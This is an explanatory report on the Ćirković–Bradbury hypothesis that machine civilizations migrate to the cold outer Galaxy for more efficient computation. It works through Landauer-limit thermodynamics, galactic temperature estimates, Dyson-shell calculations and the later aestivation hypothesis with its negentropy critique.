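# The Ćirković–Bradbury migration hypothesis: would machine civilizations move to the cold outer Galaxy?

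## What did Ćirković and Bradbury propose, and why?

The migration hypothesis is a proposed answer to Fermi's paradox, which is that we have good reasons to expect many old civilizations in our Galaxy but see no sign of any. Under the hypothesis, civilizations that last long enough come to care a great deal about computation. Because computation takes less energy in colder surroundings, they move their computers away from the starlit regions of the Milky Way and out towards its dark edge. On this account, we see nobody because the advanced civilizations have left the part of the Galaxy that we search. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer at the Belgrade observatory, and Robert Bradbury, a computer scientist in Seattle, proposed the hypothesis in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which they circulated in 2005 and published in the journal *New Astronomy*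 in 2006.

### An old question that had become harder

In 1950, before anyone could search for other civilizations by radio, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was. Michael Hart and Frank Tipler later turned the question into an argument, which the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) summarizes in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. A species with spaceflight should need only a few million years to colonize the Galaxy, so if such species exist, some should be here by now. Since none are here, Tipler concluded that they do not exist and that searches for them should stop.

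SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has mostly meant radio astronomy. Since Project Ozma in 1960, astronomers have pointed radio telescopes at other stars and listened for transmissions that no natural source would produce. They have found none, but this is weaker evidence against other civilizations than it may seem. In the model of *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026), a signal reaches us only if the other civilization's space age overlaps with ours, after allowing for the signal's travel time. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) similarly finds that several civilizations lasting between about 5,000 and 100,000 years could exist, even at the same time, and never detect one another. The silence is harder to explain if a civilization lasts for many millions of years, as Ćirković and Bradbury had in mind.

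Ćirković and Bradbury thought recent work had made the Fermi paradox "even disturbing" by 2005. Astronomers had found more than 150 planets around other stars. Biologists had found microbes living in conditions once thought lethal, along with evidence that life began early in the Earth's history. Engineers had written serious studies of interstellar travel. The evidence that bears most directly on Fermi's question is the median age of Earth-like planets, which they cite as 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years, compared with about 4.6 billion for the Earth.

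The number comes from Charles Lineweaver (2001), in *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, who actually gives it as an average, with an uncertainty of 0.9 billion years. Lineweaver reasoned that rocky planets need heavy elements, which stars build up slowly, but that stars very rich in heavy elements tend to have giant planets in close orbits, which destroy any Earth-like planets as they move inward. He combined these effects with the history of star formation and found that about 74% of Earth-like planets are older than ours. Zackrisson, Calissendorff and colleagues (2016), in *Terrestrial planets across space and time*, supported his result with detailed models of galaxy formation, finding mean ages of about 7 billion years for rocky planets around Sun-like stars and 8 billion around red dwarfs. A head start of nearly two billion years is hundreds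 of times longer than Hart and Tipler's colonists would need.

In *The Galactic Habitable Zone and the Age Distribution of Complex Life*, Lineweaver, Fenner and Gibson (2004) looked for parts of the Milky Way with stars, enough heavy elements to make planets, enough time for complex life to evolve, and few supernovae nearby. They found a ring, the Galactic habitable zone, between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the Galactic centre (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light-years). The Sun lies inside it, and 75% of its stars are older than the Sun. However, they assumed that complex life takes about 4 billion years everywhere because it took that long on Earth, which rules out most young stars from the start. When they dropped this assumption and counted stars that might host any life at all, only about 30% were older than the Sun. The lower percentage does little to weaken Fermi's paradox, because dropping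 the assumption adds young stars to the count and removes no old ones.

### Two answers they did not like

One common explanation for Fermi's paradox is the "rare Earth" hypothesis, which says that the Earth is so unusual that intelligence has arisen here and almost nowhere else. Ćirković and Bradbury object that it abandons the Copernican assumption that the Earth is a typical member of its class. Their objection is more a statement of method than a refutation. Any observer lives on a planet that produced observers, however rare such planets are, so our existence is poor evidence that the Earth is typical.

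The other possible explanation for the silence is that civilizations destroy themselves or are destroyed by asteroid impacts or gamma-ray bursts. Ćirković and Bradbury object that a catastrophe would have to catch every civilization, since a single survivor could spread across the Galaxy, and few proposed catastrophes are that thorough. Their own migration hypothesis must also hold for every civilization. They add that humanity's sixty years with nuclear weapons give "at least a vague Bayesian argument" against the idea that civilizations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power, though sixty years is very little evidence.

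Ćirković and Bradbury do not claim to have ruled out either answer, and they allow that a combination of several explanations may be the best anyone can do.

### From intelligence to computation

Ćirković and Bradbury wanted to explain how old civilizations could exist and still be out of sight, and they took the first half of their explanation from Dick's work. Dick argues that the oldest civilizations, if there are any, could be billions of years old, and that over such times cultural change outruns biological evolution. A technological civilization that survives for more than about a thousand years will therefore almost certainly have handed over to machines or become machines. He calls the result a postbiological universe. By his rough estimate, the biological phase lasts a thousand years out of a possible billion, so only one civilization in a million is still biological.

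Human psychology is then a poor guide to what such beings want. Dick instead relies on the Intelligence Principle. It holds that cultures change mainly because they try to preserve, extend and pass on their knowledge and intelligence, and that any society that can make itself more intelligent will do so. Dick argues that a society that passes up the chance risks losing out to competitors. He acknowledges that there is no widely accepted theory of cultural evolution even for the Earth, so he has to extrapolate from current trends.

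Ćirković and Bradbury extend the principle into what they call the digital perspective. Past a certain level of complexity, the needs of information processing govern how a civilization lives. Heat is a physical obstacle to information processing that no engineering can abolish, so they conjecture that the problem of heat will dominate the policies of advanced technological civilizations, or ATCs. (They mostly leave the term loose, but a footnote suggests defining an ATC as a community immune, as a community, to every kind of natural catastrophe.)

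This conclusion goes well beyond Dick's principle, which concerns increasing intelligence and doesn't address energy use. The competition Dick describes might well favor speed over energy efficiency. Dick himself, however, thought the machines would keep studying young civilizations to learn from them, and that the machines "may be closer than we think". Ćirković and Bradbury agree that old civilizations might value the odd discoveries of young ones, but infer that the old would leave the young alone to make them. The Intelligence Principle alone does not settle which view is right.

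The concern with heat came from Bradbury. George Dvorsky, in a 2011 obituary written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), remembered him as an outspoken campaigner against ageing and an obsessive collector of writing on Fermi's paradox. He was best known for the Matrioshka brain, a late-1990s design for a computer that would use nearly all the light of a star. Its shells of machinery would surround the star like nested Russian dolls. The innermost shell would run on starlight and radiate its waste heat outward to power the next, and so on, with each shell larger and cooler than the one inside it. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a mailing-list post of December 1999, Bradbury explained that the last shell would radiate at the temperature of the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation that fills all space, or somewhat above it in a "hot" region with many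 stars. That qualification anticipates part of the migration hypothesis, because it means that a Matrioshka brain's location limits how cold its outermost shell can be.

### The argument, step by step

1. A computer that erases information must turn some energy into heat. The least it can get away with, known as the Landauer limit, is proportional to the temperature of the heat sink, meaning whatever the machine dumps its waste heat into. The same energy therefore yields more computation in colder surroundings.

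2. A refrigerator does not get round this, because the energy it uses counts against the saving. The computer has to be somewhere that is already cold.

3. The best heat sink is empty space far from any galaxy, at the 2.73 K of the microwave background. Inside a galaxy, starlight keeps solid objects warmer than that. (Gas hardly matters. Near the Sun, ultraviolet light delivers roughly a million times as much energy to a grain of dust as collisions with gas do.)

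4. Starlight thins out with distance from the Galactic centre, so temperatures fall. The heating and disruption from supernovae and gamma-ray bursts fall too, and become very small beyond about 15 kiloparsecs.

5. Moving is cheap for machines. They can travel slowly, as compact stores of information, and spend energy almost only on speeding up and slowing down. The authors say that better efficiency would repay the cost quickly, perhaps within the duration of the trip, though they print no worked example.

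6. ATCs therefore tend to migrate outward, until matter becomes too scarce to build with or burn.

ATCs would end up in the Galactic technological zone, a ring at the periphery of the Milky Way. Its outer limit depends on what kind of matter they can use. Ordinary matter thins out exponentially with distance, while dark matter falls off more gently, so the ring would be wider if ATCs could use dark matter. Ćirković and Bradbury give no radius for either case. They expect ATCs to be most common in the zone, though some could exist elsewhere. The interiors of giant molecular clouds, at around 10 K, could provide cold sites closer in, but these clouds form and disperse within about a million years and produce massive stars that explode as supernovae.

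Heavy elements become scarcer toward the outer Galaxy, by about 15% with each kiloparsec. Ćirković and Bradbury count this as an advantage, even though heavy elements are useful for building. Stars waste most of the energy they release in making heavy elements, so an ATC would rather have unburnt gas and fuse it under control. This answers the objection about building materials, but only the temperature argument gives an ATC much reason to move outward. By the figure that Lineweaver uses, heavy elements make up just 1.6% of the Sun, so gas in our own neighbourhood is nearly as good a fuel as gas at the rim.

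Parts of this proposal had been around for decades, as Ćirković and Bradbury acknowledge. At a 1971 conference in Byurakan, Armenia, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky suggested that advanced computers would use the microwave background as their heat sink. Ćirković and Bradbury consider this wrong in detail, at least for younger civilizations, because starlight would also heat the computers. The physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed looking for life on distant objects in the outer Solar System, and others had suggested that machine descendants of humanity might prefer to live there. The technological zone applies the same idea to a whole galaxy. Similar ideas had also appeared in novels. In Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the most advanced civilizations live at the edge of the Galactic disk and high above it, though for reasons unconnected with heat. Karl Schroeder's *Permanence* has a Galaxy-wide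 ecosystem around brown dwarfs, which are too small to shine like ordinary stars.

### What the argument assumes

Ćirković and Bradbury list eight assumptions, which is more than most writers on the subject volunteer. In plain words, and sorted by kind:

| Kind | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Methodological | 1. Nothing is special about the Earth or the Solar System where life and intelligence are concerned. |
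| Methodological | 2. The laws of physics are the same everywhere. |
| Methodological | 3. Life, intelligence and ATCs have natural origins. |
| Empirical | 4. Both matter and starlight thin out towards the edge of the Milky Way. |
| Empirical | 5. Habitable planets occur only in the Galactic habitable zone, but ATCs can live outside it. |
| Empirical, by extrapolation | 6. No wormholes or other exotic shortcuts exist, and interstellar travel stays slow and expensive. |
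| Empirical, by extrapolation | 7. Engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system stays difficult and expensive. |
| Behavioural | 8. ATCs tend to maximize the efficiency of their information processing, whatever their origins and culture. |

Ćirković and Bradbury describe the fifth as close to an empirical fact, which now looks too confident. *Habitability on local, Galactic and cosmological scales* (2019) reviews a rival model by the astrophysicist Nikos Prantzos in which the habitable zone covers the whole disk. When Prantzos accounts for the density of stars, the most likely place for life is only about 2.5 kiloparsecs from the centre. *The Age Distribution of Potential Intelligent Life in the Milky Way* (2015) also finds a zone unlike Lineweaver's, while agreeing that about 77% of the candidate stars are older than the Sun. The migration argument still holds if the zone is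 different, since machines can leave from anywhere, but it becomes less clear that life begins in one ring and ends up in another.

For the seventh, they point out that astronomers have seen no galaxy-sized engineering in other galaxies. This is evidence that such engineering is difficult only if those galaxies contain someone who might have tried it, and whether they do is the question in dispute.

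Ćirković and Bradbury rightly call the eighth the most controversial. They defend it by imagining two extremes towards which an advanced society might drift. It might give itself up to pleasure, like imperial Rome in the popular imagination, or strive for the greatest achievements open to it, like the athletes of Olympia. Either way, they say, it will want the greatest computational capacity and efficiency it can get.

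This argument has some merit. Computation, like money, is useful for almost any purpose, so we can guess that a civilization wants more of it without knowing the civilization's goals. But there are possibilities other than the two extremes. A civilization might care about a particular living world, or about staying as it is, or it might have a fixed number of contented members and no use for more. None of these would have much reason to move to the outer Galaxy.

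The defence also conflates capacity with efficiency, though a move can raise efficiency while lowering capacity. Suppose a move halves the temperature of the heat sink, so that at the Landauer limit each joule yields twice as much computation. If the new site supplies only a tenth of the power, the civilization computes at a fifth of its old speed. It gains only if it has a limited stock of fuel and cares about the total amount of thinking it will ever do, however slowly. A patient achiever might accept that, but it is much less obvious that the pleasure-seekers would.

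## How much would a computer gain by moving to the outer Galaxy?

Moving from the Sun's neighbourhood to the edge of the Milky Way would give an ideal, very slow computer about 20 to 30% more computation per unit of energy, but a powerful computer would gain almost nothing. Both results follow from the physics that Ćirković and Bradbury use.

### The heat cost of erasing a bit

A computer erases a bit when it resets a memory cell to a standard state, whatever the cell held before. Two possible states become one, so the cell's entropy (roughly, its disorder) falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer must release at least that much entropy to its surroundings as heat. At temperature T, this requires at least kT ln 2 of energy per bit, the Landauer limit. At room temperature the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, and at 3 K it is a hundredth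 of that.

Ćirković and Bradbury turn the limit around and ask how many bits an amount of energy ΔE can pay for:

I_max = ΔE / (kT ln 2) ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁶ × ΔE / T

Here ΔE is in ergs (ten million ergs make a joule) and T is in kelvins.

The formula also implies that refrigeration doesn't help. Suppose the surroundings are at 4 K and a refrigerator keeps the computer at 2 K. Each erasure releases half as much heat, but even a perfect refrigerator must do work to move that heat into the warmer surroundings, so the total energy needed is the same as for erasure at 4 K.

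### Starlight, dust and the square-root law

An object drifting between the stars warms up until it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Beyond about 20 kiloparsecs (kpc) from the Galactic centre, nearly all the Galaxy's stars lie further in, so Ćirković and Bradbury treat the Galaxy as a point of light. Its brightness falls as 1/R², where R is the distance from the centre. A black body, a perfect absorber and emitter, radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so its temperature falls as 1/√R. The computation a computer can do per unit of energy therefore grows as √R, and doubling the distance should give 41% more.

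Ćirković and Bradbury expect computation per erg to keep growing until the computer reaches the temperature of the microwave background in intergalactic space. They plot its maximum at different distances from the Galactic center and say that it rises "considerably" beyond 10 kpc. Ćirković repeats the argument in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009).

For the disk, Ćirković and Bradbury started from published models of interstellar dust, but dust grains are much warmer than a large object would be in the same place. The review *Diffuse Gamma Rays* gives the temperature of dust in the Galaxy as about 20 K. A grain absorbs visible and ultraviolet light well, but it is far smaller than the wavelengths at which cold objects radiate and emits poorly at them, so it has to become warmer to shed the same energy. Its temperature also depends less on the intensity of starlight. In the standard approximation that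 *Mid-Infrared Colors Vary with Galactic Environment* (2026) uses, a grain's temperature varies as the sixth root of the intensity, compared with the fourth root for a black body. The microwave background hardly affects a grain, as *Physical Processes in the Interstellar Medium* (2014) explains, whereas a large black body near the Sun gets more than a third of its heat from the background.

Large objects radiate heat better than dust, and Ćirković and Bradbury corrected for this before plotting computation against distance. But for black bodies, the background matters far more than their square-root law implies.

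### How cold is the edge of the Galaxy?

This report calculates the temperatures from Ćirković and Bradbury's own inputs, but the calculation does not appear in their paper. They put the energy density of starlight near the Sun at 7 × 10⁻¹³ erg per cubic centimetre, and that of the microwave background at about 4 × 10⁻¹³. A black body settles at the temperature where aT⁴ equals the sum of the two, with a = 7.57 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the same units. For the outer Galaxy, the table uses their point source, with a luminosity of 4.9 × 10¹⁰ Suns.

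| Distance from the Galactic centre | Starlight (10⁻¹³ erg/cm³) | Temperature of a passive black body | Computation per unit of energy, compared with here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kpc (the Sun) | 7.0 | 3.5 K | 1 |
| 20 kpc | 1.3 | 2.9 K | 1.19 |
| 40 kpc | 0.3 | 2.8 K | 1.25 |
| Far from any galaxy | 0 | 2.73 K | 1.28 |

The most a computer can gain by leaving is a factor of about 1.3. The square-root law fails because it omits the background, which at 20 kpc is already three times as strong as starlight. For a move from 20 to 40 kpc, the law predicts a gain of 41%, but the actual gain is 5%. The law is not a good approximation anywhere in the outer Galaxy, because the Galaxy only starts to look like a point at distances where its light no longer matters much.

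A higher estimate of local starlight would slightly strengthen the hypothesis. In a review of Dyson spheres (swarms or shells of structures that capture much of a star's light and re-emit it as heat), Wright (2020) puts the radiation field near the Sun at about 1 electronvolt per cubic centimetre and the lowest temperature reachable without active cooling at about 4 K. The greatest possible gain would then be a factor of about 1.5.

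When Ćirković and Bradbury wrote, nobody had studied the radiation field beyond about 14 kpc. *A radiation transfer model for the Milky-Way* (Popescu et al., 2017) fits the distribution of stars and dust to maps from COBE, IRAS and Planck, and calculates the field out to 24 kpc. In this model, visible starlight approaches an inverse-square decline beyond 18 kpc, which supports the point-source approximation. *High-Energy Gamma Rays from the Milky Way* (Porter et al., 2017) finds that the Galaxy's radiation is about as strong as the microwave background 10 kpc above the centre, compared with 11 kpc from the point-source formula.

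These models are fitted to what we see from inside the Galaxy, so they could be wrong about the rim. Popescu and colleagues, for example, leave out any infrared glow from a surrounding halo. But such errors could not make the gain large, because even with no starlight at 20 kpc, the cosmic microwave background would keep a black body at 2.73 K.

Starlight weakens by nearly a factor of 100 between the Galactic centre and the Earth, according to *The consequence of a new ISRF model of the Milky Way* (Niederwanger, Reimer and colleagues, 2018). A black body at the centre would therefore be at about 10 K, and a computer at that temperature would gain a factor of nearly 3 by moving to our distance from the centre. A civilization that begins near the Sun already has most of the benefit of moving outward.

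Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from supernovae and other sources, could add some heat. Ćirković and Bradbury leave them for later work but put their energy density near the Sun at 2.4 × 10⁻¹² erg per cubic centimetre, about twice that of starlight and the background together. Most cosmic rays would pass through a thin panel, but a solid object several metres thick would absorb most of their energy and warm to about 4.6 K near the Sun. If it could escape them completely by moving away, its gain would rise to about 1.7. This is the most generous estimate their figures allow, and it applies to a bulky machine without thin radiators to spread the heat.

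Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are more of a hazard than a steady source of heat. Ćirković and Bradbury accept that an ATC could prevent any given explosion, but they think moving to the rim would take fewer resources than preventing explosions throughout the Galaxy. This is a reasonable argument for avoiding regions where massive stars form, but it concerns safety, not the efficiency of computation.

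A computer could also get cold much more easily by reflecting the Galaxy's light. Starlight is mostly visible and near-infrared, and the glow of dust dominates between 20 and 300 micrometres, whereas an object at 3 K radiates mainly at around a millimetre. A surface could in principle reflect the shorter wavelengths and still radiate freely at the longer ones, which is the opposite of what a dust grain does. If it reflected 90% of the Galaxy's light, it would settle at about 2.84 K near the Sun, colder than a plain black body at 20 kpc. The coating would use no energy, so the objection to refrigerators doesn't apply. An ATC that can cross the Galaxy could presumably make such a coating.

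The same calculation suggests that giant molecular clouds may not be good places to keep a computer cold. Their interiors are at 10 K, while a large black body in open space near the Sun would be at 3.5 K.

### Computers make their own heat

All these temperatures are for objects that generate no heat. A working computer has to be warmer than its surroundings to shed its heat. Ćirković and Bradbury define T in their formula as the temperature of the processor, but then use the temperature of a body in equilibrium with the surrounding radiation. These two temperatures are nearly equal only if the computer uses very little power for its size.

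In *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, the astronomer Jason Wright (2023) shows that the temperature that matters for a star-powered computer is that of its own radiating surface. A shell of radius R that captures all of a star's luminosity L must eventually radiate it all away, so L = 4πR²σT⁴, where T is the shell's temperature and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. The shell's power and area therefore determine its temperature, almost regardless of where it is in the Galaxy.

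A shell around a star like the Sun has a temperature of 394 K if its radius is 1 astronomical unit (au), the Earth's distance from the Sun. To cool to 3.5 K, the shell would need a radius of about 12,700 au, or a fifth of a light-year, even if only the star warmed it. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at 1 au needs roughly the mass of the Earth. At 12,700 au, a shell of the same thickness would need about 480 times the mass of the Sun.

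A thinner shell would need proportionally less mass. However, Wright calculates that starlight would blow away a shell with less than about 0.8 grams per square metre unless it could manage the pressure. A shell at that limit would need about 19 times the mass of Jupiter, which is a plausible amount to find around a star. But if the shell had the density of water, the processors, power supply and cooling would have to fit into a layer about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Wright concludes that temperatures close to the background are unlikely unless being cold is the whole purpose of the structure.

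A shell at 30 K, which is still very cold for a machine of this power, would have a radius of about 172 au. Moving it and its star from here to 20 kpc would lower its temperature by about 0.002%, because the starlight outside would be weaker.

Machine civilizations would gain much more computation by enlarging the shell around their star than by moving to the outer Galaxy. Wright finds that the rate of computation grows as the square root of the shell's radius. Ćirković and Bradbury's law also uses the square root of a distance, but here the distance is from the machine's own star, which is by far its main source of heat. Because a shell's mass grows with its area, computation grows only as the fourth root of mass. Doubling the mass adds about 20%, and doubling the computation takes 16 times the mass. Wright's review puts a 1 au shell at about 10⁴⁷ logical operations per second and the largest,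 coldest shell possible around the Sun at about 10⁴⁹.

A civilization with too little building material to capture most of its star's light should build close to the star rather than migrate outward. It gets the most from each panel by putting it as close as the machinery can stand, because the extra power outweighs the loss of efficiency.

Wright's results also count against Bradbury's Matrioshka brain, whose nested shells each run on the waste heat of the one inside. At the Landauer limit, the number of bits a machine can erase depends only on how much entropy it can add to the starlight before releasing it. One outer shell can add all of it. An inner shell does some of the work earlier but doesn't raise the total, and lowers it if the engines are imperfect. Nested shells do make sense for computers that use far more than the minimum energy per operation, if that energy doesn't depend on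 temperature. Wright estimates that for activities of this kind, five shells with temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could extract about 3.6 times the star's luminosity in useful work, because each shell can use the energy again. But the Landauer limit gives no reason to move such computers somewhere colder, so the main motive for migration doesn't apply to them.

Computers might also save most of the energy they use to erase bits. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so its logic need not erase anything. Wright points out that it would still make errors, and that correcting them means erasing bits, which takes the usual amount of energy. Cold surroundings would therefore still help, but reducing the error rate by about a fifth would save as much energy as moving out of the Galaxy. Ćirković and Bradbury add that their formula might not apply to quantum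 computers, which might instead be limited by the Margolus–Levitin bound. This bound limits how many steps per second a system with a given energy can take, and it does not depend on temperature.

### The machine that could gain

The hypothesis works best for a computer that carries its own fuel, has a very large radiator and has plenty of time. If its surface is at 4 K, it can shed about 6 microwatts per square metre near the Sun and about 10 at 20 kpc, so it could run about 70% faster there without getting warmer. The advantage grows at lower temperatures, and a black surface at 3 K could shed some heat at 20 kpc but none near the Sun.

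These amounts of power are so small that a 100-megawatt computer, comparable to a large data centre today, would need 16 million square kilometres of radiator near the Sun, nearly the area of Russia. At 20 kpc it would need just under 10 million, about the area of China.

The journey itself would take little energy, as Ćirković and Bradbury say. Accelerating to a thousandth of the speed of light and stopping again takes about one millionth of the machine's rest energy (its mass times c²). Hydrogen fusion releases 0.7% of the fuel's rest energy, so with perfect engines, a machine made mostly of hydrogen would use about 0.014% of its mass as fuel. Climbing against the Galaxy's gravity takes additional energy of the same order. At this speed, travelling the 12 kpc from the Sun's orbit to 20 kpc from the Galactic centre would take about 39 million years.

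A machine this cold would need longer than the journey time to recover the energy spent on moving, contrary to what Ćirković and Bradbury hoped. Suppose the machine has a kilogram of hydrogen for each square metre of radiator and does as much computation as it could at 4 K near the Sun. At 20 kpc it could do the same work at about 3.6 K, using roughly a tenth less power. It would take about 5 billion years to save the energy it spent on starting and stopping. Its fuel would last more than 3 trillion years, so it would eventually save more energy than the move used. A lighter machine would recover that energy sooner, but a machine that used much more power per square metre would be too warm to benefit.

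A computer that migrates should also bring its fuel, because there is much less to collect at the rim. If the density of ordinary matter falls exponentially with a scale length of about 3 kpc, the value Ćirković and Bradbury use for the disk, each square kiloparsec at 20 kpc from the Galactic centre has about a fiftieth as much matter as one near the Sun. Dust is more spread out, with a scale length of 5.2 kpc in the model by Popescu and colleagues, but each square kiloparsec at 20 kpc still has only a tenth as much dust as one near the Sun. The density of dark matter falls to about a sixth of its local value, though it may not be usable as fuel.

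The slightly better fuel does not make up for this. If the gradient in heavy elements continues to 20 kpc, the share of usable fuel in the gas rises by little more than 1%, while the share of metals and silicon for building falls by a factor of seven.

A machine would therefore gain from migrating only if it would accept a few microwatts per square metre and wait billions of years for a saving of about a tenth. A machine that patient could also stay where it is until the microwave background cools. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) calculate a gain of up to 10³⁰ from doing so in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*.

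## If cold helps computation, why not wait for the universe to cool?

A civilization that waits could get far more computation out of its energy than one that moves, because the universe will become much colder than the edge of the Galaxy is now. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković himself made this argument in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2016), ten years after the migration paper. They call it the aestivation hypothesis, after the dormancy of some animals during hot seasons. Under this hypothesis, old civilizations have already spread widely, and we don't see them because almost all of them are dormant.

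### What waiting would gain

The microwave background cools as space expands. Because the expansion is speeding up, the cooling will become exponential, until the background reaches a minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. It can't get colder because an accelerating universe has a horizon, beyond which nothing can ever reach us, and the horizon gives off a trace of radiation. Sandberg and colleagues expect the background to reach this temperature in about 1.4 trillion years. At the Landauer limit, a joule could then erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can today. By comparison, leaving the Galaxy now would increase the number by a factor of about 1.3. If a civilization could convert matter entirely into energy, the Earth alone could eventually power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

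In practice the gain would be smaller. At the floor, a computer the size of a supercluster of galaxies would need 100 quadrillion years to shed the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues think 10⁻⁸ K is more realistic, because at lower temperatures bits flip mainly through quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does not prevent. The background will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and the gain would still be a factor of nearly 300 million. The supercluster computer would then run on about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of a very large power station, and complete 10⁹³ erasures. If it hurried to finish within 10³³ years, in case protons decay, its own heat would warm it to a few millionths of a kelvin and it would complete about 10⁹⁰. (The paper prints 10⁸⁰, but its own figures for power, time and temperature give 10⁹⁰.)

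### Sleepers and their guards

The hypothesis rests on six assumptions:

1. Some civilizations matured much earlier than ours.
2. They can expand over large volumes and control what is there.
3. They have solved their problems of internal coordination.
4. They can hold their territory against other civilizations.
5. At least some mature civilizations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is largely invisible.

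Sandberg and colleagues cite the migration paper twice, first for the idea that nearly any rational agent would find resources and information processing useful, and later in discussing the sixth assumption. There they say that nearly any number of civilizations could hide in the galactic halo, the sparse region of old stars and dark matter that surrounds the disk, if they used almost no energy. They take this location from the migration paper but don't need its reason for going there, because a sleeping civilization has little heat to shed.

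The second assumption contradicts the migration paper. Ćirković and Bradbury compare advanced civilizations to city-states, which stay compact and within their limits. They doubt that a machine civilization would gain anything by scattering itself across the Galaxy, because the speed of light would keep its parts from thinking together. They also reject policing the Galaxy because it would take too many resources.

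A civilization that aestivated at home would leave everything else to its impatient neighbours, whom we ought to see. It might also wake to find that latecomers had used up its stars. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect sleepers to spread out first and set up automatic guards. The guards would stop invaders, young civilizations and the sleepers' own members from wasting resources, perhaps by banning self-replicating probes. They would have to work for hundreds of billions of years, but a system that keeps slowly adding backup copies of itself has some chance of lasting indefinitely.

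Aestivation can account for civilizations that don't want to sleep, because the guards would restrain them, whereas migration has no such mechanism. If one early civilization controls our region, all others there have to follow its rules, whatever they want. But it is hard to say what the guards would forbid. In an online discussion of *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, one commenter asked why a sleeping civilization would stop anyone from building Dyson spheres if the energy that stars waste is trivial beside a 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting.

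By Sandberg and colleagues' figures, a star radiates away only about 0.07% of its mass in its lifetime, so a civilization that can turn matter into energy wastes little by letting it shine. A neighbour that only collected starlight would not harm the sleeper unless it grew into a rival. The guards therefore better explain why nobody has conquered the Galaxy than why we see no Dyson spheres.

A sleeping civilization would face larger losses as colliding galaxies throw out gas, stars and dark matter, and the expansion of space carries other clusters permanently out of reach. By collecting distant matter before it became unreachable, a civilization could multiply its supercluster's supply more than 2,000 times, but this would turn much of the mass of whole galaxies into radiation, and astronomers have seen nothing like that. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that any sleepers near us either want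 only their own galaxy or supercluster, or do not mind if their distant parts lose contact. The researchers suggest looking for places where something is suppressing the loss of matter from galaxies, or for clusters that are heavier than cosmology predicts.

### Could a civilization do both?

Physically, a civilization need not choose between moving and waiting, or between staying compact and spreading. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) suggests that it could do most of its computing in efficient places while sending probes and archives that require few resources to nearby stars.

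Waiting would at first make moving more worthwhile, because the cosmic microwave background fades while the stars keep shining. Suppose the background had vanished but the Galaxy were as bright as it is today. A passive black body, which the same inputs put at 3.5 K near the Sun and 2.9 K at 20 kpc today, would then settle at 3.1 K near the Sun, 2.0 K at 20 kpc and 1.4 K at 40 kpc. A civilization that stayed near the Sun would get only about 12% more computation per joule by waiting, while one that moved to 40 kpc would get more than twice as much as one that stayed. Ćirković and Bradbury's square-root law, which fails today because of the background, would then hold.

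Starlight also makes the wait longer. Sandberg and colleagues mention that stars will still be shining when the cosmic background reaches its minimum temperature, but they leave starlight out of their calculation. No reachable distance from the Galaxy would dim it enough to allow a temperature of 10⁻⁸ K. A sleeping civilization would have to outlast the smallest stars, which burn for around 10 trillion years. By then the inner Galaxy would be dark too, so a civilization willing to wait that long would have little reason to move outward first.

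### The objection from negentropy

The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel and the economist Robin Hanson wrote the main criticism of aestivation, *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019). They argue that the basic resource for computation is negentropy rather than energy, because erasing a bit only moves its disorder somewhere else. Negentropy is how far a system is from its maximum disorder, and therefore how much more disorder it can absorb. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy, however cold the universe is.

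The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase information when the resulting disorder goes into a heat bath such as the microwave background. The background is already as disordered as its energy allows, so it can absorb more disorder only by taking in more energy, and the amount depends on its temperature. Most of the matter around us is less disordered than its energy allows, so it can absorb disorder without taking in more energy.

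An engine running between two blocks of metal, one at 400 K and the other at 200 K, can power a machine that erases bits and puts the disorder into the cooler block. If each block needs one joule to warm by one kelvin, the blocks will have absorbed the disorder of about 1.2 × 10²² bits by the time both reach 300 K. No heat goes into the sky, so the sky's temperature doesn't affect the result, whether it is 3 K or 10⁻³⁰ K.

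Bennett and colleagues say that Sandberg's team overlooked this by treating resources as something like a perfect battery, which can supply a great deal of work but cannot absorb disorder. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* does allow that ordered matter could pay for erasures directly, but it supposes that making such matter would take work unless nature had left some untapped. Bennett and colleagues reply that nature has left vast amounts. On their account, waiting pays only after a civilization has

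- taken control of all the matter it can reach, so that no heat leaks out against its wishes, and
- used that matter up, so that everything is at the same temperature.

They then model what happens at that point. The civilization has a finite reservoir of matter at temperature T_R, with heat capacity C (the energy needed to warm it by one kelvin). The sky is an unlimited bath at a lower temperature T. As the reservoir cools to T, it gives up heat equal to C(T_R − T). Some of this has to go into the bath to carry away the reservoir's own entropy, and the rest can do work. Dividing the work by the Landauer cost per bit gives the number of erasures:

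N = (C / k ln 2) × (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T))

In this model, Sandberg and colleagues are right that waiting helps. For a reservoir at 300 K, waiting until the background reaches its minimum temperature raises N by a factor of about 10³⁰. A greedy civilization, which uses each small drop in the background temperature, gets almost nothing after its first round of erasures. If it halves the size of its steps, it takes twice as many but gets only a quarter as much from each, so the total halves and approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

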